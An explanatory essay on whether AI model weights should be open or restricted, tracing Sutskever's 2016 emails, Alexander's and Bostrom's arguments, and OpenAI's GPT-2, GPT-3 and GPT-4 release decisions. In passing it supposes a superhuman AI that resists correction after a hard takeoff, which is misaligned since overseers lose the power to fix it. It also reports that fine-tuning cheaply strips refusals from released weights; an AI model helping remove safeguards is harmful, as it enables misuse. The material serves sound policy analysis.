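# Open Weights or Restricted Access: What Sutskever, Amodei, Ng, Li and Suleyman Argue Is Safer

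## What does it mean to open or restrict an AI model, and what is each side afraid of?

A company or university that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it, and on what terms. It can post the finished model online for anyone to download, keep it on its own computers and sell access, or share nothing. For frontier models, the most capable at a given time, this choice has become a dispute about safety as much as about business, and people who helped build modern AI disagree about it. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman argue, for different reasons, that somebody must keep control of the most powerful systems. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li defend open research and open models. Much of the dispute depends on what exactly a developer gives away when it releases a model.

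### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of numbers, usually billions of them. At the start of training they are arbitrary. The developer then runs huge quantities of text through the model, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model predicts the text a little better each time. The final numbers are the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the model, and can run it with suitable computers and some standard software, without the developer's permission or an internet connection.

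Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Training the finished weights on a comparatively small set of new examples changes them slightly and alters the model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a university on texts in a language that the large developers neglect. This costs a small fraction of the original training, because the expensive learning has already happened.

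Safeguards, or guardrails, are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some of them into the weights by fine-tuning the model until it refuses to explain, say, how to culture a pathogen. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. When a developer releases the weights, only the trained refusals go with them, and further fine-tuning can remove those. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the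 safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

### The range of access

AI models can be released with varying degrees of openness, though people in this debate tend to speak only of "open" and "closed" models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this a false dichotomy and uses a finer scale from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, the platform where developers post models for others to download, distinguishes six levels from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different division is more useful for the arguments of Sutskever and the others, one that separates publishing knowledge from giving access to the model.

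| What the developer does | What outsiders can then do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes research papers | Read the method, criticise it, and build on it with their own money and computers | The code, the data and the model |
| Publishes code and training data | Inspect what went into the model, and repeat the training if they can afford it | The finished weights, if it holds them back |
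| Releases the weights | Run the model offline, fine-tune it, study its inner workings, pass copies on | Any code and data it withheld, and whatever a licence lets it enforce in court |
| Offers a public service | Send requests and get answers; sometimes fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's machines | The weights, the filters, the usage records, and the power to bar a user or withdraw the model |
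| Serves vetted users only | If approved, use capabilities that the public does not get | All of that, and the choice of who gets in |
| Uses the model in-house | Nothing, beyond learning what the company chooses to disclose | Everything |

Restricted access means that the developer keeps the model's weights. The developer may offer the model as a public service, as with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, offer it only to vetted users, which is called trusted access, or use it in-house.

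A developer can also open a model gradually, which is called staged release. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing the papers and the broad design first, then opening a hosted service, and releasing the weights only when people understand the system's safety better. The term also covers releasing successively larger versions of a model while watching for harm from the smaller ones.

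### Open science, open source and open weights

A developer can share knowledge of how to make a model by publishing papers, code and data, or share the model itself by releasing its weights. It can do either without the other, and when people say "open", it is often unclear which they mean.

Open science means sharing research, including methods, results, and often the data and code behind them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker releases nothing else. Open-source AI, strictly speaking, also requires the code and the information about the data that somebody would need to study the model and rebuild it. According to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, open weights let a well-equipped outsider run the model, while open source lets them build a similar one. By that test, as Tse and colleagues point out, most of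 the frontier models that people call open source are only open-weight, because their makers do not release the datasets or the training pipeline. Amodei objects to using the term "open source" for AI models at all. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, also notes that access to training data is not the same as access to source code.

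An argument for or against one kind of openness may not apply to another. The claim that science depends on outsiders being able to repeat a result is a good reason to publish code and data, but a much weaker reason to publish weights, which on their own do not let anybody reproduce the training. The worry that a criminal might get hold of a dangerous tool counts heavily against releasing the tool's weights. It counts much less against publishing a paper on the method, because the criminal would still need the chips, staff and money to train a model. If the worry is about a rich and reckless rival laboratory, the paper may be the greater risk, or close to it, because the rival already has the chips and may lack only the method. A claim that openness is safe or dangerous is therefore hard to judge without knowing what would be shared and who is expected to use it.

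### Why a release is final

When someone sends a question to a hosted model, the text goes to the developer's servers, where a filter may screen it before the model answers. Another filter may screen the answer, and the developer can keep a record tied to the user's account. If users find a way around the model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or tighten the filter, and every user gets the corrected version whether they want it or not. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, the developer can switch it off.

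None of those controls come with a download. The person who holds the weights runs them on a machine that the developer cannot see, so the developer has no record of the requests and no account to close. Filters are present only if that person installs them, as are the hidden marks that some providers attach to AI-generated text and images so that others can recognise them. The developer can publish a repaired version, but the old file still works, so the repair helps only where people adopt it. The developer also cannot recall the file. It can delete the copy on its own web page, but other people will already have copies that they can pass on. A developer can therefore open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as one of the defining features of open weights.

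Both sides accept this account of the mechanics. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A few days earlier, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had signed NVIDIA's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that the original developer cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They disagree with Amodei about how much this matters and what to do.

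Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control over it. The developer sees requests and answers but has a narrow view of what customers do with them. Thieves may steal the weights. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes remove its refusals, as Zhan and colleagues did in an experiment that *MAIAM* also cites. A competitor can also put questions to the model in bulk and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Amodei estimates that this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Even with open weights, Tse and colleagues observe, the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

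### The two fears

Those who would restrict access most fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to many actors, some of them malicious or careless. They fear it most because one person with the skill to strip the safeguards from a model can share the result with thousands who lack that skill. Borders do little to stop this, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

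In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous an altered copy could become, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already in circulation. This was a judgement about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. OpenAI then released the weights. Hundreds of altered copies with the safeguards removed have since appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues, who put the number of such variants of all advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face in the thousands. They mention no attack carried out with one. The case shows how fast altered copies spread and how little the maker could do about it.

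Power is concentrated when a few companies, governments or people control a decisive capability and others cannot check them. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is an example of what worries people. Its website names "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives the company's total reported funding as $8 billion. Yet in late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still described the product only as mysterious. If the company succeeded and kept the system in-house, a small group would control it and everyone else would have to trust them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company is close to succeeding, which is part of the complaint.

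The holder might equally be a state. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for repression or permanent military superiority. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that such a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Each camp recognises the other's fear, since Amodei fears power concentrated in the wrong hands and the signatories of the July letter grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The choice is hard because reducing one danger can increase the other, a tension central to Solaiman's 2023 account. If a developer withholds the weights, fewer people can misuse them, but the developer alone decides who may use them.

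### The five people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the lab its first argument for becoming less open. He is now chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which went public in the autumn of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*). Anthropic keeps Claude's weights closed. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

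Andrew Ng founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online course provider Coursera. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, that he dismisses warnings of human extinction as science fiction. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he accuses AI companies of stoking fear to block free models. He is describing regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

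Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the image database that a generation of researchers used to train computers to recognise objects, and has taught at Stanford since 2009. In November 2026 the chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of her company, World Labs, and she became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). She mainly defends open research. World Labs says it remains committed to "widely accessible open models", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

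As of 21 November 2026, Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026), published that day, reports his warning about AI systems that improve AI. He favours regulation and says dangerous technology requires "containment", by which he means the technical, legal and social means to control it, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down.

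## What was Sutskever's original argument for making OpenAI less open?

### The founding case for openness

Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, helped write its original promise of openness. On 11 December 2015, he and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, signed the announcement introducing OpenAI as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. They also wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

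That is how the sentence reads on OpenAI's website now, but it originally ended "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that wording the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. So the public promise had a safety exception from the start, though the announcement left open who would apply it.

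OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely because they thought many people with AI would keep any one bad actor in check. In an interview quoted at length in Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked the company's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would be empowering a Dr Evil who picked up their work. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor too. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be far more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr Evil got hold of it. His answer assumes that the defenders' AIs are about as capable as the attacker's, and that the defenders have time to use them.

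In private, the founders had already reserved the right to withhold some of their work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, contains a plan Altman sent Musk in June 2015 that included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November, he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Altman, Musk and Sutskever were to sit on the board. But a few weeks later, Altman simply told Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

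### The emails of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk about interviews in which Musk and his colleagues were praising open-source AI. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing was no panacea for safety, and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name was blacked out in earlier releases of the email, but it appears in the version from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman that Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

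Hassabis was not neutral. Altman had proposed OpenAI to Musk in May 2015 so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first, and OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for the same researchers. Hassabis could still be right, and when Musk forwarded his message to Sutskever, Sutskever did not treat him as wrong.

Sutskever's reply first restated the essay's argument. If there is a hard takeoff, in which an AI system rises very fast from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. He therefore wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took the company's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and he thought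 it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup".

### Alexander's race

Sutskever condensed a long essay by Alexander into one sentence, and the essay makes the better case. Alexander thought Levy, Musk and Altman were wrong to focus on a Dr Evil who would misuse superhuman AI. That worry assumes somebody can use such a system, but the difficulty, usually called the control problem, is getting it to do what its builder intends at all. He therefore replaced Dr Evil with Dr Amoral, who wishes nobody harm and simply wants to finish first. His rival, Dr Good, is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The only hope is that the best researchers join Dr Good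 and give him a lead. If Dr Good then publishes his findings, he loses that lead and the most careless person in the world can set the pace.

All this is much worse if takeoff is hard. Alexander imagined an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. Dr Good would learn little about the superhuman system from testing the cow-level one, and the superhuman system might also resist attempts to correct it. Distributing AI to everyone would achieve nothing, because almost immediately after the first useful system appeared, nobody would control any of them.

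Alexander's main evidence for such an abrupt change was evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that a small difference in intelligence near the top makes an enormous practical difference, and that an AI could cross it by adding hardware, since its size isn't limited by a birth canal as a human brain's is. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb. People instead built up knowledge and passed it on, which took thousands of years of trial and error. The comparison supports the claim that a slightly cleverer species can transform the world, but gives no reason to think it would do so in a month.

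Alexander compared the possible losses without claiming to know how takeoff would go. If takeoff is slow and control is easy, secrecy risks letting one company become too powerful, a problem governments have some experience handling. If takeoff is hard and control is difficult, openness risks killing everyone. He would prefer Google ruling the world to everyone dying. The comparison is persuasive if the likelihoods of the two outcomes are not wildly unequal. It also assumes that secrecy protects against extinction, which is true only if Dr Good is the one keeping the secret.

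### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument that Sutskever took from the essay has four premises:

1. Takeoff is hard. An AI of roughly human ability gets far beyond that level before anyone can respond.
2. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, so a developer who ignores safety can finish sooner.
3. Openness hands the method to everyone, including people who could not soon have found it for themselves.
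4. Someone unscrupulous has enough hardware to use the method.

If all four premises are true, someone unscrupulous can build an unsafe AI before careful developers finish a safe one, and its takeoff leaves no chance to correct the mistake. Sutskever stated the premises about takeoff and the difficulty of safety as conditions and gave neither a probability. A reader could accept his reasoning and still prefer openness because they think a hard takeoff is very unlikely. The probability would have to be low, though, because nobody can take back a published method.

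To justify his policy, Sutskever also had to assume that the laboratory keeping the method secret would spend the time it gained on safety. *Should AI Be Open?* assumed this by calling the developer Dr Good, but OpenAI could offer only its own assurance. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI, whatever its intentions, had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor, and that by publishing its results it was helping further competitors to appear, some of them less careful. Secrecy would stop OpenAI's results from helping new competitors, but it would not change OpenAI's effect on DeepMind.

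### If takeoff is slow

Suppose that AI improves over many years and that several developers always have systems of similar strength. A reckless developer can still use the published method to build something unsafe, but that system will be only a little more capable than its rivals. People will have time to notice its faults, and other AIs can help to contain it. Premise 1 is then false, and so is the claim that one reckless builder decides everything. Altman's answer to Levy looks reasonable in this case, and Alexander likewise said that a slow takeoff is where OpenAI's model "makes the most sense".

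The speed of takeoff also determines how much secrecy helps. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A lead of a few months is longer than the whole takeoff in Alexander's cow example, but it would hardly matter if the same rise took ten years.

A slow takeoff does not make openness safe, however. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* informed much of Alexander's essay, took up the question later in 2016 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), which thanks both Hassabis and Suleyman for comments. His chief worry was that openness makes the race between developers closer. If the leading developer has a working AI but needs another six months to design and test its controls, a comfortable lead lets it stop and do that work. If its rivals have the same code,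 stopping may mean losing first place to someone who will not stop, and the more rivals there are, the likelier it is that one of them goes ahead without safeguards. This danger requires a close race and a large prize for winning, but it does not require a takeoff within a month.

Bostrom also had two replies to the idea that many AIs keep each other in check. First, AIs built from the same published code may share a flaw and so fail together. Openness could increase the number of AIs while making them more alike. Second, some technologies may favour attackers. If a destructive microbe becomes cheap to engineer but remains expensive to protect against, a world with thousands of independent actors is in danger even if nearly all of them are good. Altman's comparison with ordinary crime assumes that defence is roughly as easy as attack, as it is for some crimes.

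### If safety methods spread too

Sutskever considered what happens when everything becomes public, which might include the techniques for making AI safe. If those techniques were free and simple and did not reduce performance, developers would have no reason to leave them out. Safe AI would then no longer be harder to build than unsafe AI, so Premise 2 would fail.

Safety methods may not "cost nothing" to use. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and publishing the method does not make it faster. A developer in a hurry will download the method for building the AI and ignore the method for restraining it. Some controls may also depend on the details of a particular system, so nobody can devise or publish them until the rest of that system exists. Sharing safety methods therefore helps with developers who are careless out of ignorance, but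 much less with the "unscrupulous" ones Sutskever described, who are careless by choice.

Sharing safety research is still worthwhile. Bostrom was ambivalent about nearly every other kind of openness, but he called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asked which aspects of research should be open and which closed. A laboratory that published its safety work but withheld its methods for building capable systems would be acting in a way fully consistent with Sutskever's argument.

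The best argument for going further is that it allows outside scrutiny. A developer that overestimates what its AI can do soon finds out, because the AI fails at the task, but one that overestimates how safe its AI is may not find out until it is too late. Bostrom therefore thought that outsiders might improve safety work more than they speed up everything else. But outsiders can only examine what developers share, and Sutskever's email does not mention this drawback of his policy.

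### Who has the hardware?

Premise 4 greatly limits who could pose the danger. Alexander's "most careless person in the world" cannot do much with a published method and a laptop. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He believed that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the general abilities of a human being, would cost less than $10 billion. At those prices, the unscrupulous person is a large company or a state. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander in favour of open-source AI, also considered the scale of computing when discussing whether takeoff would be fast or slow,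 and campaigned against secret, large-scale projects.

However, Sutskever expected hardware to become less scarce. He thought it would get ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would let more people enter the field. The same email lists what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, including to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Eighteen months earlier, he had feared that someone unscrupulous would have overwhelming hardware. Wanting it for OpenAI is consistent with that fear if OpenAI is scrupulous.

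Bostrom used a small model to show how much the answer to whether public knowledge spreads power more widely depends on what is still missing. In the model, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. One researcher working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* researchers, the probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*) and *q*^*k*. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. As an illustration, if *ry* = 0.1 and the team has ten researchers, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed when five ideas are missing, but only 6.6 times as likely when openness has supplied four of the five.

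OpenAI's founders wanted this levelling, but it could still leave power concentrated. If a single last idea sets off a hard takeoff and enough hardware is already available, openness increases the chance that a small group finds the idea and gains control of the future. If chips are the bottleneck instead, openness favours whoever already owns them, which in 2016 meant large companies and governments. Bostrom did not know which case would hold and called the effect ambiguous. Either way, Musk and Altman had made a stronger claim for openness as a cure for concentrated power than the model supports.

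### Science and recruitment

Sutskever's email was about what science, meaning methods and code, to publish on the way to AGI. He did not discuss releasing a trained model's weights, and his argument would have to be adjusted to cover them. Someone who downloads weights does not have to train the model, so his condition about hardware matters less. But if takeoff is as abrupt as Alexander feared, the first system to take off will probably do so at the lab that trained it, before anyone has released its weights. Anyone who cites the email against today's downloadable models needs a further argument about misuse, which Sutskever did not make there.

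His reason for staying open in the meantime had nothing to do with safety. AI researchers like to publish, because publication builds their reputations, and a laboratory that allows it can hire better people. Musk had made the same calculation about the founding announcement, telling Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". There is nothing disreputable in this. It does mean that the policy had two clocks running, since danger would grow as AI came closer and the usefulness of openness for hiring would decline as OpenAI became established. Both pointed towards closing at about the same time, so a later decision to close could not by itself reveal which of them had prompted it. (By March 2023, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers working on ChatGPT-like* (2023), Sutskever was also talking about competition.)

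OpenAI (2024) first used the email publicly in a March post that lists Sutskever among its authors. The post quotes him to show that Musk knew the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email does show that, but the quotation in the post's text stops just before the clause about recruitment.

### Open as sharing the benefits

Most of the disagreement about the email concerns its redefinition of "open". In March 2016, Brockman included a version of it in draft answers to the magazine *Wired*, which he cleared with Musk. He wrote that OpenAI would give away its research for now, might later hold back a dangerous technology, and would always give away "all the benefits". So the founders did not keep the idea secret, but it differed from the promise Altman had made to Levy.

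If a laboratory publishes its method, other people can use it even if the laboratory changes its mind, changes hands or goes bankrupt, whereas a promise to share the benefits helps them only if the laboratory keeps it. Sutskever's wording also delays the sharing until after somebody has built the AI, when the builder is strongest and everyone else has the least bargaining power.

A promise to share the benefits of AI leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit and how much of it each person gets. Four days after OpenAI's launch, Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?* (2015) quoted the philosopher Patrick Lin asking who gets to define the "good outcome for all" that OpenAI was promising. Altman had given Musk an answer that June. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what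 that meant when it was not obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By March 2024 the company was citing the free version of its product, with hundreds of millions of users, as evidence that it was sharing the benefits. The free version is a benefit, but the company chose it and can withdraw it.

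Bostrom agreed with Sutskever that a laboratory might sensibly start open and close later, since most of what it published early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But he pointed out that one of the main reasons for wanting openness was the hope that nobody would monopolise AI, and a policy that a laboratory can reverse whenever it likes "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share anything.

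The redefinition still has some merit, because competing developers have less reason to cut corners to win if they believe they will share in the gains even if they lose. A believable promise of shared benefits would therefore reduce the danger Sutskever was worried about without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous method. Bostrom mentioned ways to make such promises firmer, including joint research ventures and companies owning stock in one another, but the January email contains no mechanism for doing so.

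### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the chief executive post and initial control of the board. Musk's own email of 13 September was milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, of whom he would appoint a quarter.

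Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that it would change. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, they wrote, but he had shown during the negotiation that control mattered a great deal to him. OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was really on the way to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it.

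They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported two days later that Altman had admitted he had lost a lot of trust with both of them.

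OpenAI published this correspondence while Musk was suing it, and chose emails that suit its side of the case. The email is still good evidence of what Sutskever thought, because he and Brockman wrote it seven years earlier to the two people it criticises and risked losing both by sending it. He feared concentrated power as well as reckless competitors. In December 2015 the founders' remedy for concentrated power had been to give AI to everyone. In this email, Sutskever and Brockman propose "some other structure" without describing it, and they never suggest that OpenAI could guard against a dictator by publishing its research. Sutskever could hardly have suggested that, given what he had written in January 2016, because unscrupulous people could also have used a published method.

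That left everything to governance, meaning the board, the shares and the people who could say no. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had nearly agreed to Musk's terms. They said they had been thinking about their financial return two or three years ahead, had kept quiet for fear of losing him, and had been ready to leave the question of long-term control unaddressed while Altman held out. Musk replied within ten minutes that this was the final straw. He left the board the following February.

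## Did safety or competition close OpenAI's models?

### The Charter

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles for its work on AGI. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It would instead share more of its work on safety, policy and standards, which is roughly the division Bostrom had favoured.

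The Charter describes competition only as a danger. OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, and it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It also committed to avoiding uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". A reader in 2018 would have expected that if OpenAI ever closed its models, it would do so because its work had become dangerous.

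### GPT-2

OpenAI first held back a model ten months later. On 14 February 2019, seven authors, including Sutskever and Amodei, announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The language model could continue any opening a user typed. They had trained it on eight million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The authors worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing. They therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a paper and a much smaller version.

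OpenAI did not expect the secret to last and wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

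In May, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A much smaller model for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already train something similar |
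| August | 774 million | More than five groups had by now replicated GPT-2, and four research institutions were studying it |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only marginally more credible than that of the previous size |

The studies showed that the feared misuse was possible. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and it produced propaganda for each.

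But when OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* adds that the company could not know of every threat, and that a determined person could build such a model without waiting for a release. The absence of misuse is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary, since OpenAI had kept the most capable version to itself and its partners for those nine months. It is equally weak evidence that the caution worked. NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters by August, so the delay had gained little time.

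Competition hardly explains what OpenAI did with GPT-2, because the company had no product to protect and eventually gave the whole model away. The sceptics may be right that OpenAI enjoyed the great deal of attention it got, but a laboratory that only wanted publicity had no need to spend nine months on detection studies. Other developers have found staged release harder to carry out. Stability AI also planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and release the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after twelve days.

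### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI also changed how it funded its work while it was releasing GPT-2. By its own account, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and it needed billions. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion in total by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

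OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was its first product. In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) offered it through an API, a service that receives text from a customer's software and sends text back. The company gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. The first was that revenue from the API would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that GPT-3 was so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford the API. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, but nobody can adjust access to an open model if it "turns out to have harmful applications".

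The point about size is a good reason to offer a service, but OpenAI could have done that and released the weights too. The point about misuse is a safety argument, and OpenAI acted on it. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and asked how open-ended the application was, since a tool that writes anything for anyone is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. It also cut off applications that people used for harassment, spam or disinformation. OpenAI could do neither with GPT-2, because the weights were public.

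Hosting its models later let OpenAI act against more serious abusers. In a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. Neither company could have done this if the weights had been public. OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether the hackers switched to other tools.

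OpenAI gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for withholding GPT-3's weights. Nobody outside the company could tell which would have been enough on its own.

### GPT-4 and "We were wrong"

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. The report gave plenty of test results, but OpenAI had stopped sharing the science as well as the weights, and it left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for omitting these details.

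The next day, Vincent of The Verge asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach, and he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Sutskever said that if AGI is going to be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it, and that in a few years this would be "completely obvious to everyone". But he had privately expected since January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, so he was disowning the public promise more than a belief he had held for long.

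Sutskever, whose "We were wrong" made the headline, said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for closing OpenAI's models. GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to make, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a more important reason when people could easily use such models to cause great harm.

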